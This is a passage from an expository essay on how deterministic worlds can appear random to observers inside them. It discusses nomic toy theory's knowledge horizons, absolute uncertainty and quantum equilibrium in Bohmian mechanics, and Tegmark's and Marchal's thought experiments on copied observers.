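| Everything | Positions | Everything | Everything | Everything |
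| Everything | Complete own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means any set of compatible quantities, and Gonda and colleagues call this limit the knowledge-balance horizon. "Nothing" means a total horizon, and "everything" means no horizon.

Retrodiction is the easiest because the observer is free to disturb the object. She can swap the object's state with that of one of her own particles. If her record is her complete state, she then knows the object's original state exactly, regardless of her particle's earlier state. She learns only half of that state if her record is limited to positions. Either way, the object is left in her particle's earlier state, so repeating the measurement on it would reveal nothing about its original state.

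Prediction is impossible when nothing about the ready state is guaranteed. Before the interaction, the object and the observer's particles could be in any combination of states. Reversible laws never send all these combinations into a smaller set, so every combination is still possible afterwards, and the record excludes nothing about the object. This holds in any world with reversible laws, not only in the toy theory. An observer in such a world can predict something only if the starting conditions were restricted in a way that her measurements did not bring about.

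A complete ready state removes every horizon in the table. The pointer described earlier kicks the object by an amount P, so if P is guaranteed to be 0, the observer can read the position with one pointer and the momentum with another without disturbing the object. Her record still consists only of positions, so she needs at least twice as many particles as the object has. The same record could not specify her own complete state.

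If the record and the ready state are both complete, the observer knows her own state and can infer the object's from it, so she knows the whole. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem because the theorem is about distinguishing all states of the whole, and the guarantee about the ready state has already excluded most of them. The two switches that always agree are a similar case.

### When an observer knows her own state completely

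Gonda and colleagues prove that if only half the ready state is guaranteed, even an observer whose record is her complete state can make repeatable measurements only of compatible quantities. They describe this as arguably their most important result. It means that Fankhauser and colleagues were only partly right in 2024 when they thought that agents with direct access to their own complete state could break the horizon.

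The brackets show why her self-knowledge makes no difference here. A repeatable measurement leaves the same information in two places, the object and the record. Suppose that she could repeatably measure two quantities of the object, f and g. Afterwards the record would contain f and the object would still have its old value of g. Written in terms of the initial variables, these would be f + a and g + b, where a and b are quantities that the ready state guarantees to be 0. The record and the object are different bodies, so

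0 = {f + a, g + b} = {f, g} + {a, b}

When only half the ready state is guaranteed, the guaranteed quantities are all compatible, so {a, b} = 0 and therefore {f, g} = 0. This argument holds however much of her own state the observer can read. It does not apply to a complete ready state, because that guarantees both a position and its matching momentum, which have a bracket of 1.

This horizon only prevents the observer from learning the object's complete state without changing the object. In the example with two pointers, suppose she reads the pointers' momenta as well as their positions. She sees that the kicks were 1 and 2, so she can work out that the object started with position 3 and momentum 5, then had position 4 and momentum 5, and now has position 4 and momentum 3. She knows its complete state at all three times, and with the laws she can calculate its future for as long as nothing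 else disturbs it. Anybody who repeats her measurements will get different results, although she could work out in advance how each of her own kicks will have changed them.

So an observer in the toy theory can be really ignorant of the object's present state only if her ready state is limited and either her record is limited too or nothing about her ready state can be guaranteed. Real observers seem closest to having a record made of positions and a partly known ready state. Marks on paper and needles on dials are records made of positions, as is every measurement result in Bohmian mechanics.

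### Where a complete ready state could come from

In the toy theory, even a careful observer cannot prepare a pointer whose position and momentum are both known. With such a pointer, she might hope to measure whatever she liked. Gonda and colleagues show that no allowed process can turn a ready state into a more informative one. If a pointer is known to be at 0 with any momentum, its possible states form a line, with one state for each momentum. The laws can tilt the line, so that for example the momentum is known and the position is not, but they can't shrink it to a point. An observer can swap a perfectly prepared particle into her pointer, but only if somebody already has one.

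Similarly, an observer with a complete record and a half-guaranteed ready state can find out exactly which state she has put an object in, but she can't choose that state. If she could choose it, she could also make complete ready states.

Even half a ready state needs an explanation. In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues assumed that the observer could see her own pointer's position and start measuring when it had a definite value. Gonda and colleagues now regard this justification as problematic and treat the ready state as an independent assumption. They suggest that it might come from thermodynamics, since the universe seems to have begun in a highly ordered, low-entropy condition. They also mention evolution, which might favour systems whose records reliably guide their behaviour. Neither suggestion explains why an observer should have exactly half a ready state.

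An observer in a world with these laws can't escape the horizon by being clever. But a world with the same laws, and just as deterministic, could be set up so that its inhabitants' pointers started with exact, known momenta, and they would never face a horizon. For everyone else, the laws and the world's starting conditions together make the horizon unavoidable.

A horizon doesn't make an observer's record patternless either. Suppose she alternates between measuring an object's momentum and its position, with a fresh pointer each time. Each position measurement changes the momentum by an amount she can't deduce. If the pointers' momenta are disordered, her momentum readings will be disordered too. But if every pointer happens to have momentum 2 and her first reading is 5, the next readings will be 3, 1 and −1, and she will soon guess that −3 comes next. Her guess will be right, but the theorem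 still holds because she can't prove from her record that the next pointer will be like the earlier ones.

### Heisenberg and Spekkens

This resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more sharply a quantum particle's position is defined, the less sharply its momentum can be. Heisenberg at first explained the principle much as in the pointer example, by saying that interaction with the apparatus inevitably disturbs whatever determines the result. Niels Bohr thought that nobody could correct for this disturbance, because it involved discontinuous quantum jumps. He instead based uncertainty on the fact that some experimental arrangements exclude each other, and Heisenberg later accepted part of this view. A well-known difficulty with the disturbance explanation is that a quantum particle may have no definite position or momentum before anyone measures it, and so nothing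 to disturb. The toy theory avoids this difficulty because every particle in it has both at all times.

The resemblance is limited because, under Heisenberg's principle, the spread in position times the spread in momentum is never less than a fixed amount set by Planck's constant. The toy theory has no such constant. If an observer knew her pointer's momentum to within 0.01, she would know the size of the kick to within 0.01, and she could in principle know both more precisely under classical mechanics. In quantum mechanics, complete ready states are never available because the apparatus is also subject to the uncertainty principle, whereas the toy theory has to assume that they are missing. Many textbooks can say that classical measurements may be as precise as one likes because they assume that the apparatus starts in a known state.

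The toy theory matches another simple theory much more closely. In 2004, the physicist Robert Spekkens asked how much of quantum mechanics would follow if people could never know everything about an otherwise classical world. He adopted a *knowledge-balance principle*, which says that when someone knows as much as possible about a system, the amount they know equals the amount they lack. Suppose a particle has three possible positions and three possible momenta. Its nine possible states form a three-by-three grid. A person may know which column the particle is in, or which row, or the value of certain combinations such as position plus momentum. Each narrows the nine states down to three, and nobody can know the exact square.

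Spekkens used this restriction to recover many phenomena that people had thought were distinctively quantum. He imposed it as a rule, without explaining what enforces it or how anyone gains knowledge. Nomic toy theory has the same states and laws as his theory, but Fankhauser and colleagues added a physical account of the observer and derived exactly the restriction that Spekkens had postulated. Their account explains more than his, though Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that it has drawbacks, chiefly the assumption that nobody has a complete ready state.

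It also explains only part of quantum mechanics. Spekkens's theory reproduces the stabiliser part, a limited set of quantum states and measurements, and the match is exact only when each quantum system has an odd number of levels. In his theory, as in the nomic one, every measurement has a result that is settled in advance and doesn't depend on what else is measured at the same time. Theorems show that the predictions of full quantum mechanics cannot all come from results settled in this way. Gonda and colleagues add that their approach would be hard to extend to the full theory. People disagree about what the underlying states are in quantum mechanics, and the observer and the object may not have separate states at all.

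The theory covers only part of classical physics, because its laws are linear. If the initial difference between two possible histories doubles, so does the final difference. This includes free motion, constant forces and ideal springs, where the energy is at most quadratic in position and momentum, but not gravity between planets or collisions between billiard balls. The rule about brackets holds for all frictionless mechanics, however, so exact readings of incompatible quantities would probably have the same problem there. It is less clear whether a nonlinear interaction could give an observer rough information about both quantities at once. The theory also has only one observer at a time, and she doesn't choose her measurements. Wolpert's theorems are not limited to one observer or one set of laws, but they do not establish which facts about a particle an observer will be unable to measure.

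## Uncertainty that cannot be removed in Bohmian mechanics

Nomic toy theory reproduces only part of quantum mechanics. Bohmian mechanics is also deterministic, but it matches all the predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Louis de Broglie proposed it in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. It describes a single world whose particles always have exact positions.

That world also has a *wave function*, Ψ, which assigns a complex number to every possible *configuration*, meaning every arrangement of all the particles at once. A complex number has a size and a phase, which is an angle like the direction of a clock hand. Schrödinger's equation determines how the wave function changes, and the phase determines how the particles move. For a particle of mass m,

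velocity = (ħ/m) × (how steeply the phase changes at the particle's position)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The steepness can depend on where all the other particles are, however distant. Anyone who knew the wave function and every position at one moment could calculate the whole future. In Newton's physics she would need the momenta as well, but here a particle has no velocity except the one that the wave function gives it.

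Goldstein (2007), in *Bohmian Mechanics and Quantum Information*, illustrates this with the two-slit experiment, in which electrons build up a striped pattern on a screen. Each electron goes through one slit, and where it lands depends on where in the slit it started. The wave goes through both slits and steers the electrons into stripes. Experimenters don't know where each electron starts, so they can't predict where in the pattern each spot will appear.

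In an undisturbed hydrogen atom at its lowest energy, the wave function's phase is the same everywhere, so the electron stands still. Its position differs from atom to atom even before anyone measures it, so experimenters who locate the electrons in a thousand such atoms get scattered results.

According to the Born rule, the probability of finding the particles in some configuration is the squared size of the wave function there, |Ψ|². Bohmian mechanics turns this into a statement about where particles actually are. Imagine a large collection of similar systems, all with the same wave function ψ, and let ρ be the density of their actual configurations. The systems move with velocities v, so the density changes as the density of a fluid would:

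∂ρ/∂t + div(ρv) = 0

Schrödinger's equation implies that |ψ|² obeys the same equation with the same v, so if ρ equals |ψ|² at one time, the two are equal at all times. A collection with ρ = |ψ|² is in *quantum equilibrium*, and physicists call the property that preserves this equality *equivariance*.

### What the rest of the world reveals about one part

There is only one universe, however, and it started in one configuration. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, therefore asked what a probability distribution over its starting configurations could mean. Physicists observe how often each result occurs when they do similar experiments at different places and times in this one universe.

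So they needed a wave function for a small part of the universe, such as an atom. Let x stand for the possible configurations of the atom, and let Y be the actual configuration of everything else. The atom's *conditional wave function* is

ψ(x) = Ψ(x, Y)

In other words, put the actual positions of all the other particles into the universal wave function, and what is left depends only on x. A very small universe shows how this works. An atom is in a left or a right box, and the rest of the universe has only two possible configurations, a and b. The table gives |Ψ|²:

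| | Rest of the universe: a | Rest of the universe: b |
|---|---|---|
| Atom on the left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Atom on the right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the actual configuration of the rest of the universe is a, the relevant column is 0.4 and 0.1. Rescaling these numbers to add up to 1 gives the atom's |ψ|², which is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right.

The definition also accounts for the "collapse" of the wave function that textbooks add by hand. When an instrument measures which box an atom is in, the universal wave function develops two separate parts, one with the pointer at "left" and one with the pointer at "right". The actual pointer is in only one of these places. If that is "left", the atom's conditional wave function is now zero in the right box. The other part of Ψ still exists, but it no longer affects how the particles move. (The many-worlds account treats both parts as equally real.)

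Now suppose, as a mathematical device, that the universe's starting configuration is a random draw from |Ψ|². By equivariance, its configuration at any later time has the distribution |Ψ|² for that time. It follows that

P(atom is at x, given Y) = |ψ(x)|²

In the little universe, if the rest is in configuration a, the probability that the atom is on the left is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which is what the atom's own wave function gives. The proof is little more than the definition of conditional probability. Y is the exact position of every particle outside the atom, which is far more than anyone could ever find out, yet even someone who knew all of it could not predict the atom's position better than |ψ|² allows.

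### Why a better instrument doesn't help

Dürr and colleagues call this limit *absolute uncertainty*. Their argument that nobody can get around it runs as follows:

1. Whatever an observer knows about a system must have some physical basis, such as a brain state, a printout or the position of a dial.
2. That basis lies outside the system, so it is part of the system's surroundings.
3. Once the system's wave function is given, its configuration has no further correlation with its surroundings.
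4. So no record can contain more information about the system's present configuration than |ψ|² does.

Dürr and colleagues answer the objection that a record could consist of velocities rather than positions. They argue that memories and documents nearly always consist of arrangements of matter, and that any significant difference in velocity soon becomes a difference in position.

Suppose an inventor has a device meant to show which box an atom is in. She tries it on 10,000 atoms whose wave functions are divided equally between left and right, and it shows a green light for 3,000. If the device has not interacted with the atoms, then the choice of those 3,000 depended only on their surroundings, and about half of them will be on the left, as in the full batch. If it has interacted with them, and green does mean left, then the wave function of each of the 3,000 atoms now lies entirely in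 the left box. The inventor knows which box these atoms are in, but she knows nothing about their positions beyond what |ψ|² gives.

She can therefore know a position as exactly as she likes, but not for long, because a narrow wave function spreads quickly. If she knows where a free electron is to within the width of an atom, its wave function will be hundreds of kilometres wide a second later. This is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, applied to particles that always have exact positions. Dürr and colleagues compare the impossibility of a "knowledge machine" to that of a perpetual motion machine, because in both cases a general argument rules out the machine without anyone having to examine its parts.

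There are two exceptions. First, an experimenter can know more about the past. If she prepares an atom with a known, spread-out wave function and then measures its position, she knows both that wave function and where the atom was just before the measurement. Second, an observer can know more about a system that includes herself. Suppose a physicist in a sealed laboratory measures an atom and sees "left". A colleague outside would use the wave function of the whole laboratory, which still covers both results, but the physicist knows which one occurred. This doesn't help her predict what the atom will do, because the atom's conditional wave function already reflects her record.

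The limit on knowledge does not by itself make an observer's record irregular, so Dürr and colleagues also examined series of measurements. These are harder to analyse because earlier results can affect later experiments, as when a scientist depressed by a bad result takes longer to set up the next test. They proved that, as long as earlier results and the conditions of each experiment leave records, successive results behave like independent draws from the distributions that quantum mechanics predicts. An observer in almost any Bohmian world will therefore have a record that passes the usual statistical tests for randomness, although the laws fix every entry in it.

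### Typical by which measure?

The meaning of "almost any" depends on an assumption about how to measure sets of starting configurations. The universe has infinitely many possible starting configurations, so "most of them" has no meaning without some measure, just as we need area to say that a shape covers most of a page. Dürr and colleagues used |Ψ|² as the measure. Nobody drew the actual starting configuration from |Ψ|², and they did not claim otherwise. A feature of the universe is *typical* if the configurations that lack it form a tiny set by this measure.

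Suppose there are a million atoms, each with a wave function that gives 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The configurations in which fewer than 79 per cent or more than 81 per cent of the atoms are on the left make up less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the total. Dürr and colleagues proved results of this kind for every initial wave function. The results also hold for any surroundings the atoms might have, which matters because our surroundings are unusual, if only because they contain life. The exceptional configurations are still possible. Ordinary quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to finding all million atoms on the left, so this must happen in some Bohmian histories.

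Valentini (2019), in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule*, objects that this reasoning is circular, because it derives the Born rule for atoms by assuming it for the universe. If we measure the starting configurations by |Ψ|⁴ instead of |Ψ|², the same argument implies that nearly all of them violate the Born rule. For the million atoms, the ratio of left to right would change from 0.8 : 0.2 to 0.64 : 0.04, provided the boxes are the same size and the wave function is even within each. In nearly all configurations, about 94 per cent of the atoms would then be on the left.

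The usual defence of |Ψ|² as the natural measure is that it is equivariant, meaning that it keeps the same form over time, whereas a measure that was |Ψ|⁴ today would take some other, very complicated form tomorrow. Goldstein also reports a theorem that |ψ|² is the only equivariant distribution that depends on the wave function in a suitably local way. Valentini answers that a convenient property of how the universe evolves cannot determine how it started. The 2025 paper *Can Bohmian mechanics be considered complete?* similarly grants that the reasoning of Dürr and colleagues is elegant but treats quantum equilibrium as a contingent fact rather than a law.

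Goldstein has also argued that typicality differs from probability because it depends only on whether a set is tiny, not on its exact size. This doesn't remove the difficulty, since the same set can be tiny when measured by |Ψ|² and include nearly everything when measured by |Ψ|⁴.

Valentini seems right that the argument does not explain why the universe started as it did. But it does explain, from a single assumption about that starting configuration, why the Born rule holds for every small system at every time, why wave functions appear to collapse, and why no instrument can locate particles more precisely than |ψ|² allows. The baker's transformation involves a similar assumption, because the starting points that give an orderly record are exceptional only in that they take up no area.

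### Matter out of equilibrium

The laws of Bohmian mechanics make sense without the Born rule, as *Born rule in Schroedinger-Newton scenarios of semiclassical gravity* (2026) also notes. In Valentini's extreme example, every electron in a two-slit experiment starts at the same point in its wave, so they all land on the same spot and there are no stripes.

Valentini thinks the universe may have begun out of equilibrium and reached it later, much as a gas settles to a uniform temperature. The same flow carries both ρ and |ψ|² and mixes them together. Valentini and colleagues simulated a collection of two-dimensional oscillators (similar to weights on springs) with a wave function that combined 25 energy states. The positions did not start out distributed as |ψ|², but after five periods of the wave function their distribution, slightly blurred, was almost indistinguishable from it. In some other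 simulations, a small difference remained.

This explanation also depends on the assumption that the original distribution had no fine structure that would make it evolve away from equilibrium. Valentini accepts this and says that only observation can justify the assumption. The mathematics is also disputed. According to *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the physicist Aurélien Drezet has argued that the stirring and blurring in Valentini's theorem cannot establish that a system relaxes to equilibrium.

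If matter out of equilibrium still exists, absolute uncertainty does not always hold. Suppose an observer wants to locate a particle whose wave function is a millimetre wide, using a pointer whose wave function is equally wide. She arranges an interaction that moves the pointer by a thousandth of the particle's distance from a mark. This hardly affects the particle's wave function, but the pointer moves by a micrometre at most. With an ordinary pointer she would learn almost nothing, because it could have started anywhere within its millimetre. She could use a pointer with a much narrower wave function, but then the interaction would narrow the particle's wave function too.

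If her pointers are out of equilibrium and all start within a nanometre of the centre of their wave functions, however wide those are, she can read their shift and locate the particle to within about a micrometre. She can then repeat this to follow the particle's path. Such a pointer plays much the same role as a complete ready state in nomic toy theory. Valentini has shown that observers with matter of this kind could also send signals faster than light.

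Physicists have looked for violations of the Born rule, but laboratory experiments, the light of distant quasars and the amount of helium in the universe all agree with it. Valentini's best hope of finding a violation is the early universe, because simulations indicate that the expansion of space delays relaxation at very long wavelengths. If so, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang should vary less than expected across large areas of the sky. There are hints of this in data from the Planck satellite, but measurements at large scales are noisy because there is only one sky to observe. In 2019 Sandro Vitenti, Patrick Peter and Valentini found that a model with the predicted deficit fitted the data about as well as the standard one. As of Valentini's 2024 survey, *Pilot-wave theory and the search for new physics*, the data still showed no clear statistical preference for the model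 with the deficit.

That survey proposes several other places to look. Dark matter might include particles that stopped interacting too early to reach equilibrium, and radiation from their decay might violate the Born rule. The guiding equation can also give infinite velocities where the wave function is zero, so Valentini expects new physics there, which might disturb equilibrium during violent collisions. *Towards a test of the Born rule in high-energy collisions* (2025) developed this idea, and *First constraint on Born-rule violations at high-energy colliders* (2026) set a limit on violations of the Born rule. The 2026 paper also remarks that physicists have tested the rule rather poorly for such a fundamental principle. Nobody has found matter out of equilibrium yet.

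### Laws, starting conditions or position

An observer in a Bohmian world is uncertain partly because she is inside it. Someone outside who knew the wave function and the configuration could calculate every result. But being inside is not enough to make the results random. Under the same laws, an observer in a world where every electron starts at the same point in its wave would see every electron land on the same spot, and she would soon learn to predict where they land.

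The laws aren't enough either, although they make equilibrium very hard to escape. Once everything within reach is in equilibrium, any instrument made from it is too, and Valentini describes the inhabitants as trapped in a state of "quantum death". They couldn't build anything to escape it without the new physics that Valentini hopes for.

The difference depends on how the world started. Roderich Tumulka, who defends the typicality approach, avoids this conclusion by treating the typicality of the initial configuration as a fundamental law. Valentini thinks it makes no sense to call a restriction on the initial state a law. But if laws are the best summary of everything that happens, as Loewer and Hoefer hold, Tumulka's proposal is reasonable, because a single short statement about the start accounts for a vast number of results. If we accept his proposal, the randomness is unavoidable by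 law. Otherwise, it is unavoidable only in worlds that started in equilibrium or have since reached it, and ours appears to be one of them.

In either case, the observer lacks an ordinary fact about the world, such as an electron's position within its wave. If she had a complete description of her Bohmian world, she could find herself in it and read off what she was about to see, unless it also contained an exact double of her.

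## How copying an observer makes a deterministic process look random

The world may well contain exact doubles of everyone. If space is infinite and matter fills it evenly enough, every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, and Tegmark (2008), in *Many Worlds in Context*, estimated that your nearest copy is about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. You and your copy have the same memories, but your lives will probably eventually differ. A complete description of the cosmos would include both lives, but you couldn't tell from it which was yours, so you couldn't use it to predict your own future.

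Doubles make your future uncertain only if they share your past and then see different things. About 10 to the power 10⁹¹ metres away, there should be a region 100 light-years in radius that exactly matches ours. Your double there will have the same perceptions as you for the next century, so your predictions for that century don't depend on which of the two you are.

Infinite space isn't necessary either. Tegmark describes a thought experiment, using classical physics, in which a woman takes a sedative in a hospital. While she sleeps, doctors build a perfect copy of her, memories included. In the morning a bell wakes both people in identical-looking rooms, one with a sign reading 0 outside its door and the other with a sign reading 1. Both people remember taking the sedative and feel like the woman who took it.

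Before either of them goes outside, the anaesthetist asks her to bet on her room number. Tegmark thinks she should accept even odds, because even if she knew the position of every atom in the universe, she wouldn't know which of the two people she was. When she opens the door and reads the sign, the digit will seem random to her.

Now suppose the doctors copy both people the next night, all four the night after, and so on. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 people in 1,024 identical rooms, and the number on each door has ten binary digits, one for each round. Every possible ten-digit number is on exactly one door. The number of doors with k ones is 10!/(k!(10 − k)!), which gives:

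| Ones in the number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |

In all, 912 people (120 + 210 + 252 + 210 + 120), or 89 per cent of them, have between three and seven ones among their digits. (The paper misprints two of the counts, but its 89 per cent is right.) After 100 rounds, more than 99.99 per cent would have between 30 and 70 ones.

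The odds would be the same if the hospital had only one patient and drew lots for her room, or if it had one patient and one room and tossed a coin for each digit on the door. Someone who woke with only her memories and her door number to go on could not tell which of these had happened.

### Why most copies have a patternless record

A record can have equal numbers of ones and zeros and still be orderly, like 0101010101. To show that the copies see apparent randomness, Tegmark relies on a 1909 theorem by Émile Borel, which implies that almost every infinite binary sequence is normal, in the sense defined earlier for the digits of π. But a normal sequence can also be very orderly. If you write the counting numbers one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), you get a normal sequence that a very short program can print.

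The earlier count of short descriptions gives a stronger result. In any fixed language, fewer than one in 2ᶜ binary strings of a given length has a description more than c digits shorter than itself. After 20 rounds, the hospital has 1,048,576 people, each with a 20-digit door number. Only 1,023 binary strings have nine digits or fewer, so at most that many people, fewer than 0.1 per cent, can shorten their door number by more than ten digits.

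The choice of language affects who these people are. Anyone can invent a language that gives her own door number a one-digit name, but that takes one of the only 1,023 short names available in any language.

The mathematics so far is the same as for tossed coins. But only one of the possible sequences of tosses will happen, while in the hospital every sequence, orderly or disorderly, is on somebody's door.

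The hospital also needs no disorder at the start, unlike the baker's transformation and Bohmian mechanics, where the disorder comes from the starting conditions. One sentence can describe the whole process: make a copy of everybody, do this 20 times, and number the doors. Tegmark points out that a whole collection can be much simpler than a typical member. A short program can print all the whole numbers in turn, but the shortest program that prints one particular large number is usually about as long as the number itself. Similarly, the description of the hospital is short because it doesn't single out any of the people in it, whereas a door number identifies one person.

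It follows that a patternless record requires a great many copies. Anybody in the hospital can describe her record by describing the hospital and then giving her place in the list of people. If the hospital is simple, her record can't need many more digits than her place in the list does, and one place among 1,024 takes only ten digits. A patternless record of n digits therefore needs about 2ⁿ people, unless the disorder comes from somewhere else. After 33 rounds the hospital would have 8.6 billion patients, more than the present population of the Earth. (In Everett's quantum mechanics, measurements make the copies, and there is no shortage of them.)

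### Where counting stops

We can now set out the argument from copying to apparent randomness:

1. The copying is deterministic. The procedure fixes how many people will wake and what is on each door.
2. Everyone who wakes has the same memories, and nothing in her experience shows which room she is in.
3. Each possible sequence of digits is on exactly one door.
4. So nearly everybody's record is patternless.
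5. A person who knows all this, but not which of the people she is, should give equal credence to being each of them.
6. So she should be nearly certain that her own record will turn out to be patternless.

Steps 1 to 4 describe the building and its occupants. A visitor could check a list of the rooms, and step 4 follows by arithmetic. Step 5 is a rule about what to believe, which philosophers call the *indifference principle*. They disagree about whether reason requires it, and the facts about the building don't imply it. Someone who woke up convinced that she was in room 0000000000 would not be contradicting anything on the list, and if everybody woke up with that conviction, one of them would be right.

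Even without step 5, we can say how often a policy would be right if everyone followed it. Jean-Paul Delahaye (Pour la Science, 1998) imagined a machine that sends copies of each traveller to both the Moon and Mars. If every traveller predicts "I will arrive on the Moon", exactly half of the people who step out will have been right. If everyone in the hospital expects a patternless record, nearly all of them will be right, which is a good reason for the group to adopt that policy. The indifference principle adds that each person should be equally confident about her own case.

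The argument also assumes that the woman has already woken up. Tegmark thinks she should accept the same odds before she takes the sedative, but at that point there is only one of her and she knows who she is, so that claim needs a separate defence.

### Marchal's travellers

Delahaye was reporting the ideas of Bruno Marchal, a researcher in Brussels who had been working on them for about ten years. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, starts by assuming that human beings are machines, meaning that at some level of detail, a digital replacement for a person's parts would make no difference to what the person experiences. A description at this level is a list of digits, so it can be copied, even though quantum theory forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.

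A machine in Brussels scans a traveller, destroys his body and sends the scan to Washington and Moscow, where two other machines rebuild him along with the diary he was carrying. Marchal defines the *first-person* view as what the traveller writes in the diary and the *third-person* view as what an observer who stays out of the machines writes down. These are close to the inside and outside views, but the diaries make the difference between the first-person and third-person views easy to check.

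The outside observer can predict everything, including that the traveller will be in both cities. But neither diary will contain the words "I find myself in both Washington and Moscow". If the traveller writes in Brussels that he will find himself in Washington, the copy in Moscow will record that he was wrong, and a prediction of Moscow fails in the same way. Marchal calls this *first-person indeterminacy*, and stresses that it exists even though the process is deterministic from a third-person view.

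Copying differs from chaos because the traveller could know the starting conditions perfectly. It also differs from the contrary device, which defeats only a prediction it is given. With copying, no prediction of a single city could be right for both people who arrive, even if the traveller kept it to himself. He could instead write that one of them will be in Washington and one in Moscow, which would be true in both diaries. Whether this leaves anything for him to be uncertain about is a hard question.

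Marchal gives each city a probability of ½ because swapping them would make no difference to the traveller. But Marchal says this is partly to keep the presentation simple, and that another measure of credibility might be better. As in the hospital example, the indeterminacy comes from the two diaries, and the odds are an additional assumption.

Marchal argues that some changes to the set-up can't affect the odds, whatever they are. Suppose the machine in Moscow waits a year before it rebuilds the traveller. He can't notice the delay, and his diary won't record it, so it should not affect what he expects. Now suppose the machine in Brussels leaves the original alone and only sends a copy to Amsterdam. This amounts to sending him to both Brussels and Amsterdam with no delay in Brussels, so the odds are the same as before. Someone may step into that machine sure that he will stay in Brussels,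 because a scan is only a kind of photograph, but the person in Amsterdam will conclude that he was wrong.

Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive. It follows only if the odds depend only on what the traveller could experience. Someone who thinks that a person survives as whoever is most closely connected to him in space and time would say that the traveller obviously stays in Brussels. Marchal recognises that the argument conflicts with such theories, so the disagreement seems to be about personal identity as much as about probability.

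A whole population could share the traveller's uncertainty. If the machines copied everyone in it, the people in each city would agree about where they were. They could settle bets with each other and, after many rounds, publish statistics. Marchal notes that the results would look to them like ordinary chance events that everyone can observe, although an observer outside the population would see nothing random. This matters because scientists also share their evidence for chance in nature.

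Marchal also argues that the laws of physics must follow from the mathematics of computation. This is a much more ambitious claim, and the travellers' uncertainty doesn't depend on it.

### The patient in room 0000000000

In Tegmark's example, one person in the hospital finds ten zeros on her door and concludes with 99.9 per cent confidence that the doctors never made the copies, because only one copy in 1,024 would see that number. She is wrong, but Tegmark answers that this is what confidence levels mean, since anyone who rules something out at 99.9 per cent confidence runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of having been fooled.

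That is true, but the woman in room 0110100011 could also say that only one copy in 1,024 would see her number. Ten zeros are more suspicious than other numbers only because some rival explanation would make them likely, such as a hoax in which there was only ever one patient and a porter painted zeros on the door. Suppose the woman who sees ten zeros initially gave this hoax a probability of one in a thousand. If she treats ten zeros as a one-in-1,024 event in the copying story and as a certainty in the hoax, she should now think the two stories are about equally likely. Her reasoning is sound, but her confidence in the true story has fallen from 99.9% to about 50%, and every such hospital has one patient in her position.

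With more rounds, people with misleading records make up a smaller share of the total, but their number grows. After ten rounds, 112 of the 1,024 people have fewer than three ones or more than seven. After 100 rounds, only about 0.003 per cent have fewer than 30 or more than 70, but that is about 4 × 10²⁵ people. So if a person accepts step 5, the argument from copying gives her good reason to expect a patternless record, but it doesn't guarantee that she will get one.

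### Unpredictable without being patternless

Copying doesn't always produce disorder. Suppose the hospital again has 1,024 people, and each has a lamp that shows one digit a day for 1,024 days. Every lamp shows 1 on a single day and 0 on all the others, and that day is different for each person. Everyone has a complete timetable of all the lamps, but nobody knows which lamp on it is hers.

On the first morning, a person who follows the indifference principle gives a credence of one in 1,024 to seeing a 1 that day. She can't work out when the 1 will come, however much she knows about the building. Yet her record will be very orderly. A description such as "zeros, except for a 1 on day 417" covers all 1,024 digits, and specifying the day takes only ten binary digits.

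In this case, copying is deterministic, every copy has the same memories and the indifference principle applies as before. But steps 3 and 4 are false, because nobody has a patternless record. Tegmark therefore goes a little too far when he claims that whenever somebody copies an observer, what she perceives will be completely indistinguishable from true randomness. Her experience is indistinguishable from that of a single patient whose day the hospital picked by lot. The process looks random to her in that sense, although the record it produces does not.

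A sequence can also be partly random. Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, describe a sequence of a thousand ones, a thousand zeros and a thousand random digits that repeats this three-part structure forever. A hospital could produce it by making copies only in the last thousand days of each cycle. No finite program prints the whole sequence, so in a loose sense it has no shorter description. But a gambler could win every bet during the ones and zeros, and a program could compress any long stretch to about a third of its length.

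### Three copies in one room and one in the other

Step 3 requires each sequence to be on exactly one door, but the hospital could have copied people differently. Suppose that in each round every sleeper becomes four people, three waking in rooms marked 1 and one in a room marked 0. After ten rounds there are 1,048,576 people but still only 1,024 different sequences. The sequence of ten ones is on 59,049 doors, and the sequence of ten zeros is on one.

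If we count different numbers, 89 per cent still have between three and seven ones. If we count people, only 47 per cent of them do, and the average person has seven and a half ones. The indifference principle tells us to count people, so that in each round the credence in waking to a 1 is ¾. But the three people who wake to a 1 have exactly the same experience, and it isn't obvious that three identical streams of experience should count for more than one. Someone who counts each different experience once will say ½. The outside view gives the number of bodies and the number of different experiences, and it doesn't settle which of them matters. (The same problem is more serious in quantum mechanics, where branches can have unequal weights.)

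If we count people, most records are also no longer patternless in the strict sense. A long record in which three-quarters of the digits are ones can be compressed to about 81 per cent of its length. Apart from the surplus of ones, it is as disorderly as before, and a gambler can do no better than bet on a 1 every time.

Delahaye, in Pour la Science, raised two other problems with the odds. Suppose a third machine secretly picks up the traveller's signal and rebuilds him on Saturn as well. Is the probability of arriving on Mars now a third? The traveller doesn't know about Saturn, so he will still say a half, which shows that his number is a credence and not a chance. It isn't surprising that he could be misinformed about how many copies there are. It is stranger that a secret copy on Saturn could change the share of travellers who see Mars without changing anything on Mars or the Moon.

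Then suppose that the third machine stores the signal and makes a new copy of the traveller every hour forever. He can't have the same probability of being each copy, because the probabilities would add up to 0 if each were zero, and to more than 1 after enough copies if each were greater than zero. Delahaye concludes that the traveller still can't predict what will happen, but that no theory of probability seems to fit the case. Unequal probabilities could add up to 1, such as a half for the first copy, a quarter for the second and so on, but nothing in the story justifies them.

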